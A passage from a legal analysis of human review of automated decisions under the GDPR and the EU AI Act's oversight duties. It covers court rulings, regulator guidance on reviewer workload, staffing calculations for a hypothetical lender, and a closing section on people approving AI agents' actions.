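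Another possible explanation, besides a reversal of the burden of proof, is that Dutch courts can expect a party that alone knows the facts to give details when it denies a claim. Uber can easily find out who in its risk team read the file and what that person knew about fraud, but a driver cannot. On this view, the driver still has to make a credible case, and the company then has to answer it with more than a general description. The fourth driver's defeat fits this explanation, since a full reversal would have made it harder for Uber to win because evidence was lacking.

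Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has been stricter about what must be established before anyone receives an explanation. On 11 June 2026, it ruled on a man's request to a credit agency for information about his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The lower court had found that a bad score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and had treated the score as a decisive factor in how companies dealt with customers.

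The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside because the lower court had not found that the company took any particular decision about the man, or that his score had driven it. The possibility that someone had relied on the score was not enough.

There is a good argument for this rule, since if nobody took a decision about the man, the agency had no decision to explain. But someone may need the information to find out whether an automated decision took place, and under this rule they can get it only after establishing that one did. An applicant with a refusal letter is in a better position, because the letter proves that there was a decision. The applicant must still show how much the software contributed, and the evidence for that is in the controller's records.

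A data protection authority can require an organisation to answer questions before anyone has proved a breach, which is how the gaps at the Dutch tax administration were found. But an authority also needs evidence to impose a ban. In the final AMAS ruling, the court treated the absence of any sign of undue reliance as favouring the service, whereas the lack of detail about Uber's reviewers counted against Uber.

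The difference between the cases probably explains much of this. Uber had already deactivated the drivers, so it should have been able to show how it made those decisions. AMAS had barely been used, and the AMS had at least described its controls in detail. An organisation whose system has run for several years should not expect a court to accept a plan, because by then it could produce case notes, override logs and examples of reviewers disagreeing with the software.

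### Caseload, time per case and fear of punishment

None of these rulings sets a maximum number of cases or a minimum number of minutes per case. In the AMAS litigation, the data protection authority pointed to shorter consultations, but the Federal Administrative Court declined to examine the point in 2020, and the Supreme Administrative Court did not take it up in 2023. The Supreme Administrative Court asked for findings about how counsellors would use the score, which could include interview length, but it did not mention a duration. The reported reasons for the 2025 ruling concern powers, procedures and controls, and contain no figure for workload.

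Fear of punishment mattered even less. No court asked whether Uber's employees had targets or what happened to those who voted to keep a driver. The Austrian offices tracked counsellors' changes to catch excessive agreement with AMAS, not to punish disagreement. A counsellor could still have felt watched when making a correction, but the outcome did not depend on this.

None of these rulings, therefore, condemns the lender simply because its reviewer signs off 200 refusals a day. But its override button, job description and training certificate would not rule out that the software was decisive, just as the counsellors' final say did not rule it out for the AMS in 2023. The reviewer has no contact with applicants and, unlike the Austrian counsellors, gets no warning for agreeing with the software too often. An applicant could also ask the court to examine the lender's log of those refusals,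 and nothing in these judgments stops the court from treating it as evidence that the review was symbolic.

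## Human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closer than the GDPR to regulating reviewers' working conditions. It requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to give the people who oversee them competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". The Act does not define support. If it includes enough time and enough colleagues, a lender could break the law just by giving a reviewer 200 refusals a day to review. The Act adds much less if support means only a manual and a helpdesk.

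The European Commission's introductory web page *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as examples of high-risk uses. A lender's credit-scoring software is therefore high-risk if it counts as an AI system, which a short list of fixed rules might not. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it, each have duties. A lender that buys its software is a deployer, while one that builds software for its own use is both and must meet both sets of duties.

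### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording, which takes account of the July 2026 amendments. The oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, a software company might build in a warning for when an applicant's data look unusual, and tell the lender to have a second person check those cases.

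Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
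- intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The power to disregard, override or reverse an output is closest to the GDPR test of authority. The lender's overseer might disregard a score by assessing the application without it, override a proposed refusal by granting the loan, or reverse a refusal already issued. The reversal would be a proper use of the overseer's powers under the AI Act, but would come too late to count as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR.

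Stopping the system differs from overriding a single decision because it affects every case. Suppose an update makes a lender's software read all incomes as zero. Overriding the refusals one by one would be impractical, so the overseer stops the system. A safe state would presumably be one in which applications wait for a person to assess them, since refusing everyone by default would do the same damage as the fault. But a lender with only one overseer would soon have a long queue.

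The provider must make all five abilities possible, but it has no control over how the deployer uses the system. It can supply a working override function to a lender whose managers discourage staff from using it. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, given Green's point that warnings about it have not reliably improved people's judgment.

### What the deployer must add

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority and competence also appear in the Article 29 Working Party's test, but the AI Act will make them legally binding on deployers once the duty applies.

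Recital 91 of the Act, which explains the deployer's role, describes competence as including an adequate level of AI literacy and links competence, training and authority to the overseer's ability "to properly fulfil those tasks". A certificate is therefore not enough if its holder cannot do the work. The recital does not mention "support", the least clear word in Article 26(2), so it does not directly clarify what that word means.

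The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed the Act's general rule on AI literacy, partly because the rule burdened smaller companies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development. The lender's overseers still need the "necessary" competence under Article 26(2).

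Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep the logs it generates, to the extent they control them, for at least six months. A bank or other financial institution can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Article 26 does not extend this provision to the duty to assign oversight, so a bank cannot rely on its general governance rules to show an authority that its overseers have the necessary support.

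### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) is the only provision in Articles 14 and 26 that sets a minimum number of human reviewers. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a football club uses such a system to look for banned fans, one steward's confirmation of a match is not enough to turn someone away.

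EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match can do great harm in these areas, so the exception removes the safeguard from some of the people who most need it. Recital 73 also keeps the burden on deployers low. The system's operator can be one of the two people, and it may be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

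The rule sets how many people must confirm each match but does not limit how many matches one person may confirm. Two stewards who each confirm 500 matches in an afternoon satisfy it, though they can hardly have examined each face. If both see the software's answer first, they may also make the same mistake without ever speaking to each other, which reduces the value of a second opinion.

The second-reviewer rule in Article 14(5) doesn't apply to credit scoring, but it is relevant to the meaning of "support" because it shows that the legislature was willing to specify numbers when it wanted them.

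### Does "support" include time and staff?

In ordinary English, "support" in Article 26(2) could mean anything from IT help to more staff. The argument for including time and staff starts from the other words in the provision. Competence and training cover what overseers know, and authority covers what they may do, so support adds something only if it covers what a competent, trained and authorised person can still lack. Good software is one possibility, but Article 14 already makes the provider responsible for most of that. The obvious remaining candidates are time to read the file, enough colleagues to share the work, and managers who back an overseer's decision to depart from the system's output.

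The purpose of oversight supports the same conclusion, since Article 14(2) requires it to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. EU courts generally prefer an interpretation that makes a provision effective (*effet utile*). An overseer with less than two and a half minutes per loan application can prevent few unjustified refusals, however well trained they are. Oversight measures must also be commensurate with the risk, so a deployer whose system can lead to people losing their jobs or homes should have to provide more support than one whose system has milder effects.

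In a parallel provision, Article 38 of the GDPR requires organisations to support their data protection officers, who monitor compliance from inside, by providing the resources necessary for their tasks. Support in EU data law can therefore include resources, although the legislature did not spell this out for overseers.

Opponents of a staffing duty can argue from that omission, because EU law expressly requires staff elsewhere. Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their supervisory authorities adequate human resources, and the Platform Work Directive, another EU law of 2024, requires enough staff for oversight. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a further example, Measure 8.2 of the code for general-purpose AI models, which requires providers to allocate "human resources", money, information and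 computing power to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The code is weaker evidence than the two laws, because it came after the Act, is voluntary and deals with different risks.

They can also object that a duty without a definition or a number is too vague to punish. If the lender's overseer may not sign off 200 refusals a day, the lender will want to know whether 100 would be lawful, and Article 26(2) sets no limit. But the GDPR requires "appropriate" security for personal data without listing the necessary locks and passwords, and authorities still fine companies for breaching that duty. A vague standard can be enforced in extreme cases even though borderline ones are hard to decide.

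### The freedom to organise resources

Article 26(3) gives the strongest support to a deployer that wants to keep regulators out of its staffing decisions. It provides that the duty to assign oversight does not affect "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when the deployer implements the oversight measures indicated by the provider. Staff and working hours are resources in the ordinary sense, so a deployer such as a lender could argue that it may decide how many overseers to employ and how long they work each day.

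An applicant can use the same sentence to argue the opposite. The freedom exists "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's measures, so it concerns how the deployer carries out oversight, and a deployer that assigns too few people to oversight is not implementing those measures. The reference to resources also suggests that the legislature expected oversight to require them. Paragraph 3 also leaves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law untouched, so the lender cannot use it as a defence under Article 22 of the GDPR.

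The applicant's reading is more convincing, though no specific number follows from it. The deployer must give overseers enough support to do their task, but may choose how. Under Article 26(2), an authority could find that one lender's overseers cannot do their job under their current conditions, and leave the lender to hire more people, assign fewer files or redesign the screen. It could not order every lender in Europe to spend ten minutes on each file. This is an interpretation. The duty does not apply yet, so no court has enforced it.

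It is less certain whether support also includes protection from punishment for overriding the system. Managers who penalise every override are plainly not supporting the overseer, but the Act does not explicitly protect overseers from such penalties, and it applies the EU's whistleblower rules only to people who report breaches of the Act.

A provider could determine how much time its customers must give overseers through its instructions for use, which Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow. If the instructions limit an overseer to 40 files a day, a lender that assigns 200 breaches paragraph 1, however "support" in paragraph 2 is interpreted. But providers have a commercial reason to leave out such a limit, since it would make their software more expensive to use, and a lender that builds its own software writes the instructions itself.

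### Guidelines and the draft standard

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* describes them as three documents, one on general principles and two on particular categories of system. They therefore do not settle what a deployer owes its overseers. The consultation ran until 23 June, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that it was unclear when the Commission would finalise the guidelines. Like the Working Party's guidelines on Article 22, they are not binding. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

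Guidelines on support itself should follow eventually, because the Digital Omnibus on AI added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue them. Member states have to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set and enforce their rules on penalties. If the Commission wrote that support includes adequate time per case, a deployer that ignored this would run a greater risk of a fine.

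Europe's standardisation bodies are also drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they had by then published only one, on quality management. The others, including the one on oversight, were still in development.

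A finished standard would help providers more than deployers. When a system conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include Article 14 but not the duty to provide support, which applies to the deployer rather than the system. A lender could therefore use software that conforms to the standard and still give its overseers too little support. The standard could influence what authorities expect of deployers, but it would not create a presumption in their favour.

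The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding document from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, distinguishes between a person who validates each action before it takes effect and one who can only reverse actions afterwards. It usually recommends validation for high-risk systems, "even if the volume of actions is high", because an infringement of someone's rights may be hard to undo. In its example of a system that proposes welfare payments, a public official examines the families' applications one by one and sets the final amount.

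AESIA does not spell out what this advice means for staffing. If a welfare office receives 1,000 applications a week and an official needs 15 minutes for each, the work takes 250 hours a week, or about seven full-time officials. An office with two officials could follow the advice only by cutting the time to around four minutes per application. The guide sets no minimum review time, caseload limit or staffing level, so either office could say that a person had validated every payment.

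Levitina argued that organisations should have to assess continuously and rigorously how well human control works, because affected people cannot influence the quality of the reviewer they get. Levitina's summary of the AI Act's requirements for overseers leaves out the requirement for support.

### How to test for support

An authority could check compliance with a questionnaire or by watching how overseers perform. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) described these as two ends of a range in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*. A questionnaire might ask whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap and quick, but an organisation can give the right answers without having effective oversight. The list of questions is also hard to complete because it could include countless items, of which Langer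 and colleagues mention maximum durations for oversight tasks as one.

The alternative is an experiment in which researchers observe overseers using the system for a set period and record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Langer and colleagues list job design and working conditions among the factors that determine whether oversight is effective, so an experiment could compare working conditions as well as screens. Such studies need people trained in research methods, and the results may not carry over from hospitals to banks. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, for instance after each software update or change of staff.

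AESIA suggests a simpler method, which it calls "forced error". The provider builds in a mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer records how its overseers respond. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a false output in live use could cause harm. Deployers would run the test before introducing the system and could repeat it as training.

A deployer can learn whether its overseers spot errors by planting mistakes, as in the lender's earlier trial with 20 among 200 files, but the result depends on the test conditions. Suppose the overseers find 15 of the 20 with unlimited time, but only 6 in a similar set at their usual pace of 200 files a day. The lender has then learnt that they are competent but that their workload prevents them from using their competence. An authority would have good evidence that they lack the necessary support. A lender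 that ran only the untimed test could honestly report a good result without discovering the workload problem.

Test cases for discrimination may have no agreed right answer because, as Langer and colleagues point out, fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. They suggest using a checklist and running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that, without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies it only after a complaint.

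The deployer's logs can provide further evidence. AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the person took. If the records also show when the overseer opened and closed each file, an authority can calculate the time per case and the share of overrides without running an experiment. But the authority can't tell from these figures alone whether the refusals the overseer confirmed were correct.

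### A duty that applies even when a human decides

A high-risk system remains subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules even when meaningful human involvement takes its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a person's part in the decision makes no difference to whether a system counts as high-risk. The reason is that it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which the deployer uses it. For example, a credit-scoring system has the same purpose whether or not a person signs the letters.

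Some systems that do not pose a significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, are exempt. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, however, the exemption is available only if the system does not profile people. The lender's software profiles applicants by using personal data to predict whether they will repay, so the lender cannot use the exemption.

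| | Article 22 GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of meaningful human involvement | The restriction does not apply | The duties still apply |
| What an authority examines | How the controller took a particular decision | The system and the deployer's oversight of it |
| If the review is only nominal | The controller needs an exception and must provide safeguards | The deployer may be in breach of Article 26(2) |
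| Telling people about the system | A duty for solely automated decisions | A duty even if the system only assists a human |

The duties in the last row weaken the incentive to claim human involvement. Article 26(11) requires the lender to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system on them, even if the system only assists the person who decides. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. A lender that persuades a court that its reviewer made the decision avoids the GDPR's duty to explain the logic, but must still meet these two.

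The AI Act is less demanding in another respect, because Article 14 requires effective oversight of the system but does not require a person to approve each decision, except for biometric matches. A lender might satisfy the Act with a well-supported team that monitors the software, stops it when necessary and investigates unusual patterns, while most refusals go out automatically. Those refusals would still be solely automated under the GDPR, so the lender would need an exception for them. Complying with either law therefore does not prove compliance with the other.

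Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents created under the Act from its supervisory authority if they need them for their work. The supervisory authority can request the documents from the deployer. A data protection authority investigating whether the lender's reviews are genuine could request the lender's oversight records this way or use its own powers to request them directly.

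### Fines, dates and older systems

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The same maximum applies to providers, who must ensure that their systems comply with Article 14. This maximum is lower than the GDPR's for breaches of that regulation's Article 22. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Digital Omnibus on AI extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. If the lender's turnover is €100 million, its maximum fine is €15 million under the general rule, or €3 million if it qualifies as a small mid-cap.

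None of this applies to the lender yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, as the National Law Review reported. The legislature gave the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as its reasons. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

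- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Many existing systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the relevant date, the duties apply to its provider and deployers only once its design changes significantly. A recital of the Digital Omnibus on AI extends this to later copies of the same type and model. A lender could therefore buy a credit-scoring product in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to support its overseers, if another customer had the same product before December 2027 and the design has not changed. Credit models need regular updates, and it is unclear which updates would count as a significant change.

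Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them, but private lenders and employers have no such deadline. If the lender keeps its old software, an applicant who objects to the reviewer's 200 refusals a day will have to rely on the GDPR.

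## Time per case and number of reviewers

The GDPR mentions neither minutes nor staffing levels, so a loan applicant who thinks the lender's reviewer was too rushed has to argue from its general rules. Regulators have added some detail. The AEPD gives the example of a competent, qualified person who has every resource except time, because they must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. Over eight hours, this means reading and analysing about 21 pages a minute. The AEPD considers that generally unfeasible, and adds that a reviewer's other duties can also make supervision impossible in practice.

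Few employers would defend such a workload, and the lender's is lighter. If each loan file has ten pages, a reviewer with 200 files a day has to read 2,000 pages, or about four a minute. A practised reviewer might just manage that, but would have no time left to compare figures, think about them or phone an applicant. Real disputes are more likely to concern a pace like this, which the AEPD's example does not settle.

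### What regulators expect

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) wrote in its March 2025 draft that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the involvement. It declined to name an ideal review time because that depends on the context, though it thought decisions with milder consequences may need less. It also warned that reviewers may not have enough time, or may not take it, when organisations put efficiency first, for instance by setting targets or requiring a minimum number of decisions a day.

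The authority kept the point in the final version, published in July. Its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives an employee hampered by time constraints as an example of how a badly arranged review can affect the decision. Two weeks later, the authority explained the legal consequence in an annex to its letter about the Dutch tax administration's selection tools, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025). Citing the July guidance, it wrote that time pressure can affect an employee's contribution so that the decision may count as solely automated after all, whereas the draft's passage on workload had gone no further than "less meaningful".

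Organisations could object to that passage. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), which summarises their responses, records no comment on it. Several respondents did ask about the legal status of the document under consultation, which is non-binding.

In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK's ICO says that ways to meet its expectations include giving reviewers a manageable caseload and having enough resources for them to spend appropriate time on their tasks. It lists mystery shopping, in which someone feeds reviewers misleading information to test them, only as an option to consider.

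The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has gone into the most detail. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that the time a reviewer needs varies with the decision. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether that person is committing an offence. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), reviewers should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they are reviewing. Those who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions should also have compulsory "cool-down" periods.

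A maximum per shift is the opposite of the daily minimum that worried the Dutch authority. The EDPS did not suggest a figure for it. It wrote the checklist for the EU's own institutions to assess themselves, not as a formal test of compliance, though a private lender could adopt it voluntarily.

Academic work raised the problem before most of these regulators did. Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) proposed criteria for judging whether people have meaningful agency in an automated system, including the time available for the task. In one of Wagner's examples, which the Dutch authority quotes in its draft, content moderators at a large social network typically had a few seconds to decide on each item that an algorithm had flagged. Wagner suspected that the company employed them partly to give the impression of human agency where there was very little.

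### What time pressure does to a reviewer

Too little time prevents a reviewer from reading the file. It may also make them rely more on the machine when they do read it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this in computational pathology, the computer-aided study of tissue samples. The 28 participants in the comparison received AI advice both with and without time pressure.

The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is roughly how far people move from their own first estimate towards the AI's. Zero means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. If time pressure had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 1.7 per cent of such experiments.

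Hurrying had a modest effect. Someone whose own estimate was 20 per cent, and whose AI suggested 60, would settle on about 39 per cent when unhurried and 42 when hurried. In lending, a shift of that size would change the outcome only for applicants close to the line. The measure also does not show whether participants' answers got worse, since relying more on good advice improves them. Such a shift is a bigger problem for a reviewer whose job is to catch the software's mistakes than for someone who uses the software as a second opinion.

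Participants who were more confident in their own ability beforehand relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A reviewer's statement that they felt sure about each refusal is therefore poor evidence that they judged it independently.

The effect of time is harder to separate from that of targets outside the laboratory. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data to find overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review. Management's performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. These employees might have worked just as fast with half the caseload if the targets still rewarded volume.

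Reviewers need enough time to review a case properly, but having it does not guarantee a proper review. In the American hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants had four minutes for each choice among five short applications, and many still followed a biased AI.

### How many reviewers the lender needs

The minimum number of reviewers follows from three quantities. Let N be the number of cases a day, t the minutes a proper review takes on average, and H the productive minutes each reviewer has in a day, after breaks, meetings and training. The reviews take N × t minutes in total, so the organisation needs at least

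N × t / H

reviewers, rounded up to a whole person.

The lender has 200 proposed refusals a day and one reviewer, who works 480 minutes a day. That allows at most 2.4 minutes per case. Suppose a proper review takes 12 minutes and 384 of the 480 minutes are productive. Reviewing all 200 cases would then take 2,400 minutes a day, or 6.25 times what one reviewer can do, so the lender needs seven reviewers. Its current reviewer can properly review 32 refusals a day.

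The lender needs at least seven reviewers at work each day. If one is ill, the other six can review 192 refusals, leaving eight for the next day. If reviewers are away for 15 per cent of working days on average, the lender must employ at least eight to have enough capacity over the year. It must also hold back refusals on busy days until somebody has reviewed them.

Adding a second reviewer to each case roughly doubles the number of reviewers needed. In its checklist, the EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Two independent reviews of each refusal would take 4,800 minutes a day and require 13 reviewers.

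Lenders resist using more reviewers because of the cost. At €34 an hour, the rate the German parliament's committee used in its estimate for the new scoring law, one reviewer costs €272 for an eight-hour day and seven cost €1,904. The six extra reviewers add about €8 per refusal. That is small compared with what a wrongly refused loan may cost the applicant, but the lender pays it on every refusal, including the 97 per cent that were right.

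The lender could reduce N by improving the software so that it proposes fewer refusals, or reduce t with a clearer screen and better training. It cannot reduce N by sending only some refusals to the reviewer, because the rest would have no human involvement. Adding staff would not fix bad software either. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises against using it until its operator has fixed the underlying problem.

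### Measuring a proper review

The calculation depends on t, the time a case requires, and the lender has an interest in choosing a low figure. Using the average time from existing records would be circular, because a reviewer with 200 files a day will spend about two minutes on each, whatever the files require.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests that organisations estimate how long reviewers typically need by going through the process with them several times, using synthetic data if necessary. The authority regards these trial runs as an essential part of testing before an organisation starts to use an algorithm, and the results can go into the data protection impact assessment.

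A trial of this kind measures how long people take, but not whether that is long enough. In the earlier test with planted errors, reviewers found 15 of 20 with unlimited time and 6 at their usual pace. The lender could repeat that test with time limits between those two. If reviewers still find 15 at 12 minutes per file but only 11 at six minutes, 12 is a defensible value for t. A shorter time would save the lender money, but reviewers would miss errors they could have caught.

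Reviewers tend to perform better in trials than in normal work, because they know they are being watched and have not yet looked at 150 files that day. The EDPS recommends regularly inserting artificial anomalies during normal work, where this harms neither the reviewer's performance nor the people concerned, and recording how accurately and quickly the reviewer responds. If accuracy drops in the afternoon, the lender should use a higher t, or a lower H, than its morning trial suggested.

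### From caseload to a solely automated decision

No provision of the GDPR limits caseload, but an applicant can argue that Article 22 does so indirectly:

1. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data.
2. Considering those data takes a certain minimum time.
3. A quota that allows less than this minimum makes such a review impossible.
4. A decision without such a review is solely automated, so Article 22 applies.

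The requirement to consider all the relevant data comes from the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines. The binding text contains only the word "solely", so a court could reject the argument at the start. Taken literally, the requirement is also too strict. If the law bars the lender from lending to children and the applicant is 15, a reviewer who confirms the date of birth can ignore the payment history.

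A weaker version avoids this problem. In its August annex, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called human intervention meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. Under this version, the reviewer has to read enough to form their own view of the case. This is closer to the word "solely" and resembles the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's inquiry into whether Uber's employees had really examined each driver's case.

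Forming a view takes time, but how much is open to dispute. A minute may be enough if the lender's software condenses each file into a half-page summary that contains what matters. But if the same software chooses the facts and proposes the refusal, the summary may leave out the facts that would have cast doubt on that proposal. A reviewer who never opens the full file is then judging the software's account of the applicant. To rely on the summary, the lender would have to show that reviewers catch as many errors with it as with the full file.

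The weakest step in the argument is inferring from a quota that proper review was impossible, because a quota sets only an average time per case. A reviewer with 384 productive minutes could spend 12 minutes on each of 20 doubtful files and 48 seconds on each of the other 180. The quota therefore does not prove that any particular applicant was denied a 12-minute review, but it does show that at least 168 of the 200 were, since 384 minutes allow at most 32 such reviews. Some of those 168 may have been simple cases that needed less time. The lender would have to identify them and explain how the reviewer recognised them as simple before reading them.

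It also matters whether the quota is enforced. If reviewers can finish 32 of 200 files and leave the rest for the next day without consequences, 200 is only a target. Whether slow reviewers are penalized is therefore part of the evidence, even if the contract calls the figure a guideline.

The lender's last defence is that even a hurried look by a human means the decision was not based "solely" on automated processing. The Working Party rejected this argument when it excluded token gestures, and the Dutch authority now says that time pressure "can" make a decision solely automated, which implies that it does not always do so. A reviewer who gets ten minutes when a trial suggests 12 still forms a view in nearly every case, so it would be strained to call the decision solely automated. The lender's position is much harder to defend if the reviewer gets 2.4 minutes, a fifth of the time needed.

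The argument therefore works when reviewers need far more time per case than they are given, provided a court accepts something like the regulators' test. It does not establish a maximum caseload for lenders in general.

A lender may lawfully refuse 200 applicants a day by solely automated decisions if an exception applies and it provides the safeguards, including human intervention on request. This could be much cheaper than having people review every refusal. If one refused applicant in 20 asks for a review, ten reviews a day at 12 minutes each take two hours. One reviewer can do that properly, whereas the lender would need seven to claim human involvement in all 200 refusals. The comparison holds only if applicants know about their right to a review and can use it easily, since every applicant who gives up saves the lender another 12 minutes.

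### Fairness and accountability

Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, whether or not a decision is solely automated. If the lender tells applicants that a person considered their case, but that person had only two minutes to do so, the statement is arguably misleading and the processing unfair. The ICO similarly warns that human review that is not meaningful may breach the same provision of the UK GDPR.

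The fairness principle does not depend on the word "solely", so it could cover a lender that gives its reviewers eight minutes per case when they need twelve. But the principle is vague, and neither the Amsterdam nor the Austrian courts applied it to workload. An applicant would do better to use it alongside Article 22 than to rely on it alone. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the Act's requirement of "necessary support" may offer another basis for a claim.

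The accountability duty is more useful in practice. In the August annex, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that the tax administration reported human intervention in more than three-quarters of its selection tools. The authority still told the administration to assess whether that intervention was meaningful. The administration had carried out data protection impact assessments on processes covering fewer than a tenth of the tools.

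The same approach would work for the lender. An authority could ask for the number of refusals, the number of reviewers and the result of any trial, then calculate the average time available per refusal. If the lender has no value for t, it can hardly show that 2.4 minutes are enough. The applicant can't tell from a daily total how long the reviewer spent on one particular refusal, but this becomes the lender's difficulty too, because it has the records that could show how long the reviewer had that file open.

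### No number, and no two cases alike

A lender may object that it cannot obey a limit that no text contains. Even the Platform Work Directive, which requires "sufficient human resources", sets no figure. This is a good objection to a fine for giving reviewers ten minutes instead of 12, because the lender could not have known where the limit lay. It is much weaker if the lender's own trial shows that reviews take 12 minutes and the lender knows that its quota allows a fifth of that.

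This answer might lead a cautious lawyer to advise the lender not to run a trial at all. Accountability reduces that temptation, since a controller that has deliberately avoided testing its arrangement has no evidence that it works. Regulators could reduce it further by counting an honest trial in the lender's favour even when the results are disappointing, as long as the lender then hires staff or slows down.

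Dutch courts use average handling times despite the other objection, that cases differ too much for an average to mean anything. Capgemini Invent (2025), in a study of how judges and court lawyers spend their time, explains that a large part of the courts' budget depends on average handling times for more than seventy categories of case. The relative prices of the categories are based on the time staff actually spend and normally stay fixed for three years. The courts use this method to divide money, and it does not limit how long a judge may spend on a case. A lender's quota should likewise let reviewers take longer over a hard file.

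Three categories might be enough for the lender. Suppose that of the 200 daily refusals, 120 are simple and take five minutes each, 60 are ordinary and take 15, and 20 are hard and take 45. The total is again 2,400 minutes, so the average is 12 and the lender needs seven reviewers. If a recession doubles the hard cases to 40 and leaves only 100 simple ones, the total rises to 3,200 minutes and the lender needs nine, although the number of refusals has not changed. The lender can still calculate how many reviewers it needs when cases differ in difficulty, but it should measure more carefully and recalculate when the mix changes.

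### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents can have even less time per decision. These agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as searching records, editing files and sending messages, and some organisations have a person approve each action before the agent takes it. An agent that proposes an action every ten seconds proposes 2,304 in 384 productive minutes. If each approval takes one minute, keeping up takes six people. One person would have to approve each action within ten seconds, or within five if supervising two such agents.

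The organisation can instead make the agent wait. The approver then has a full minute for each action but gets through only 384, so the agent does a sixth of the work it could have done. Managers will notice the idle agent but not the careless approvals until one goes wrong, so they will be tempted to hurry the approver or add a button that approves everything in the queue.

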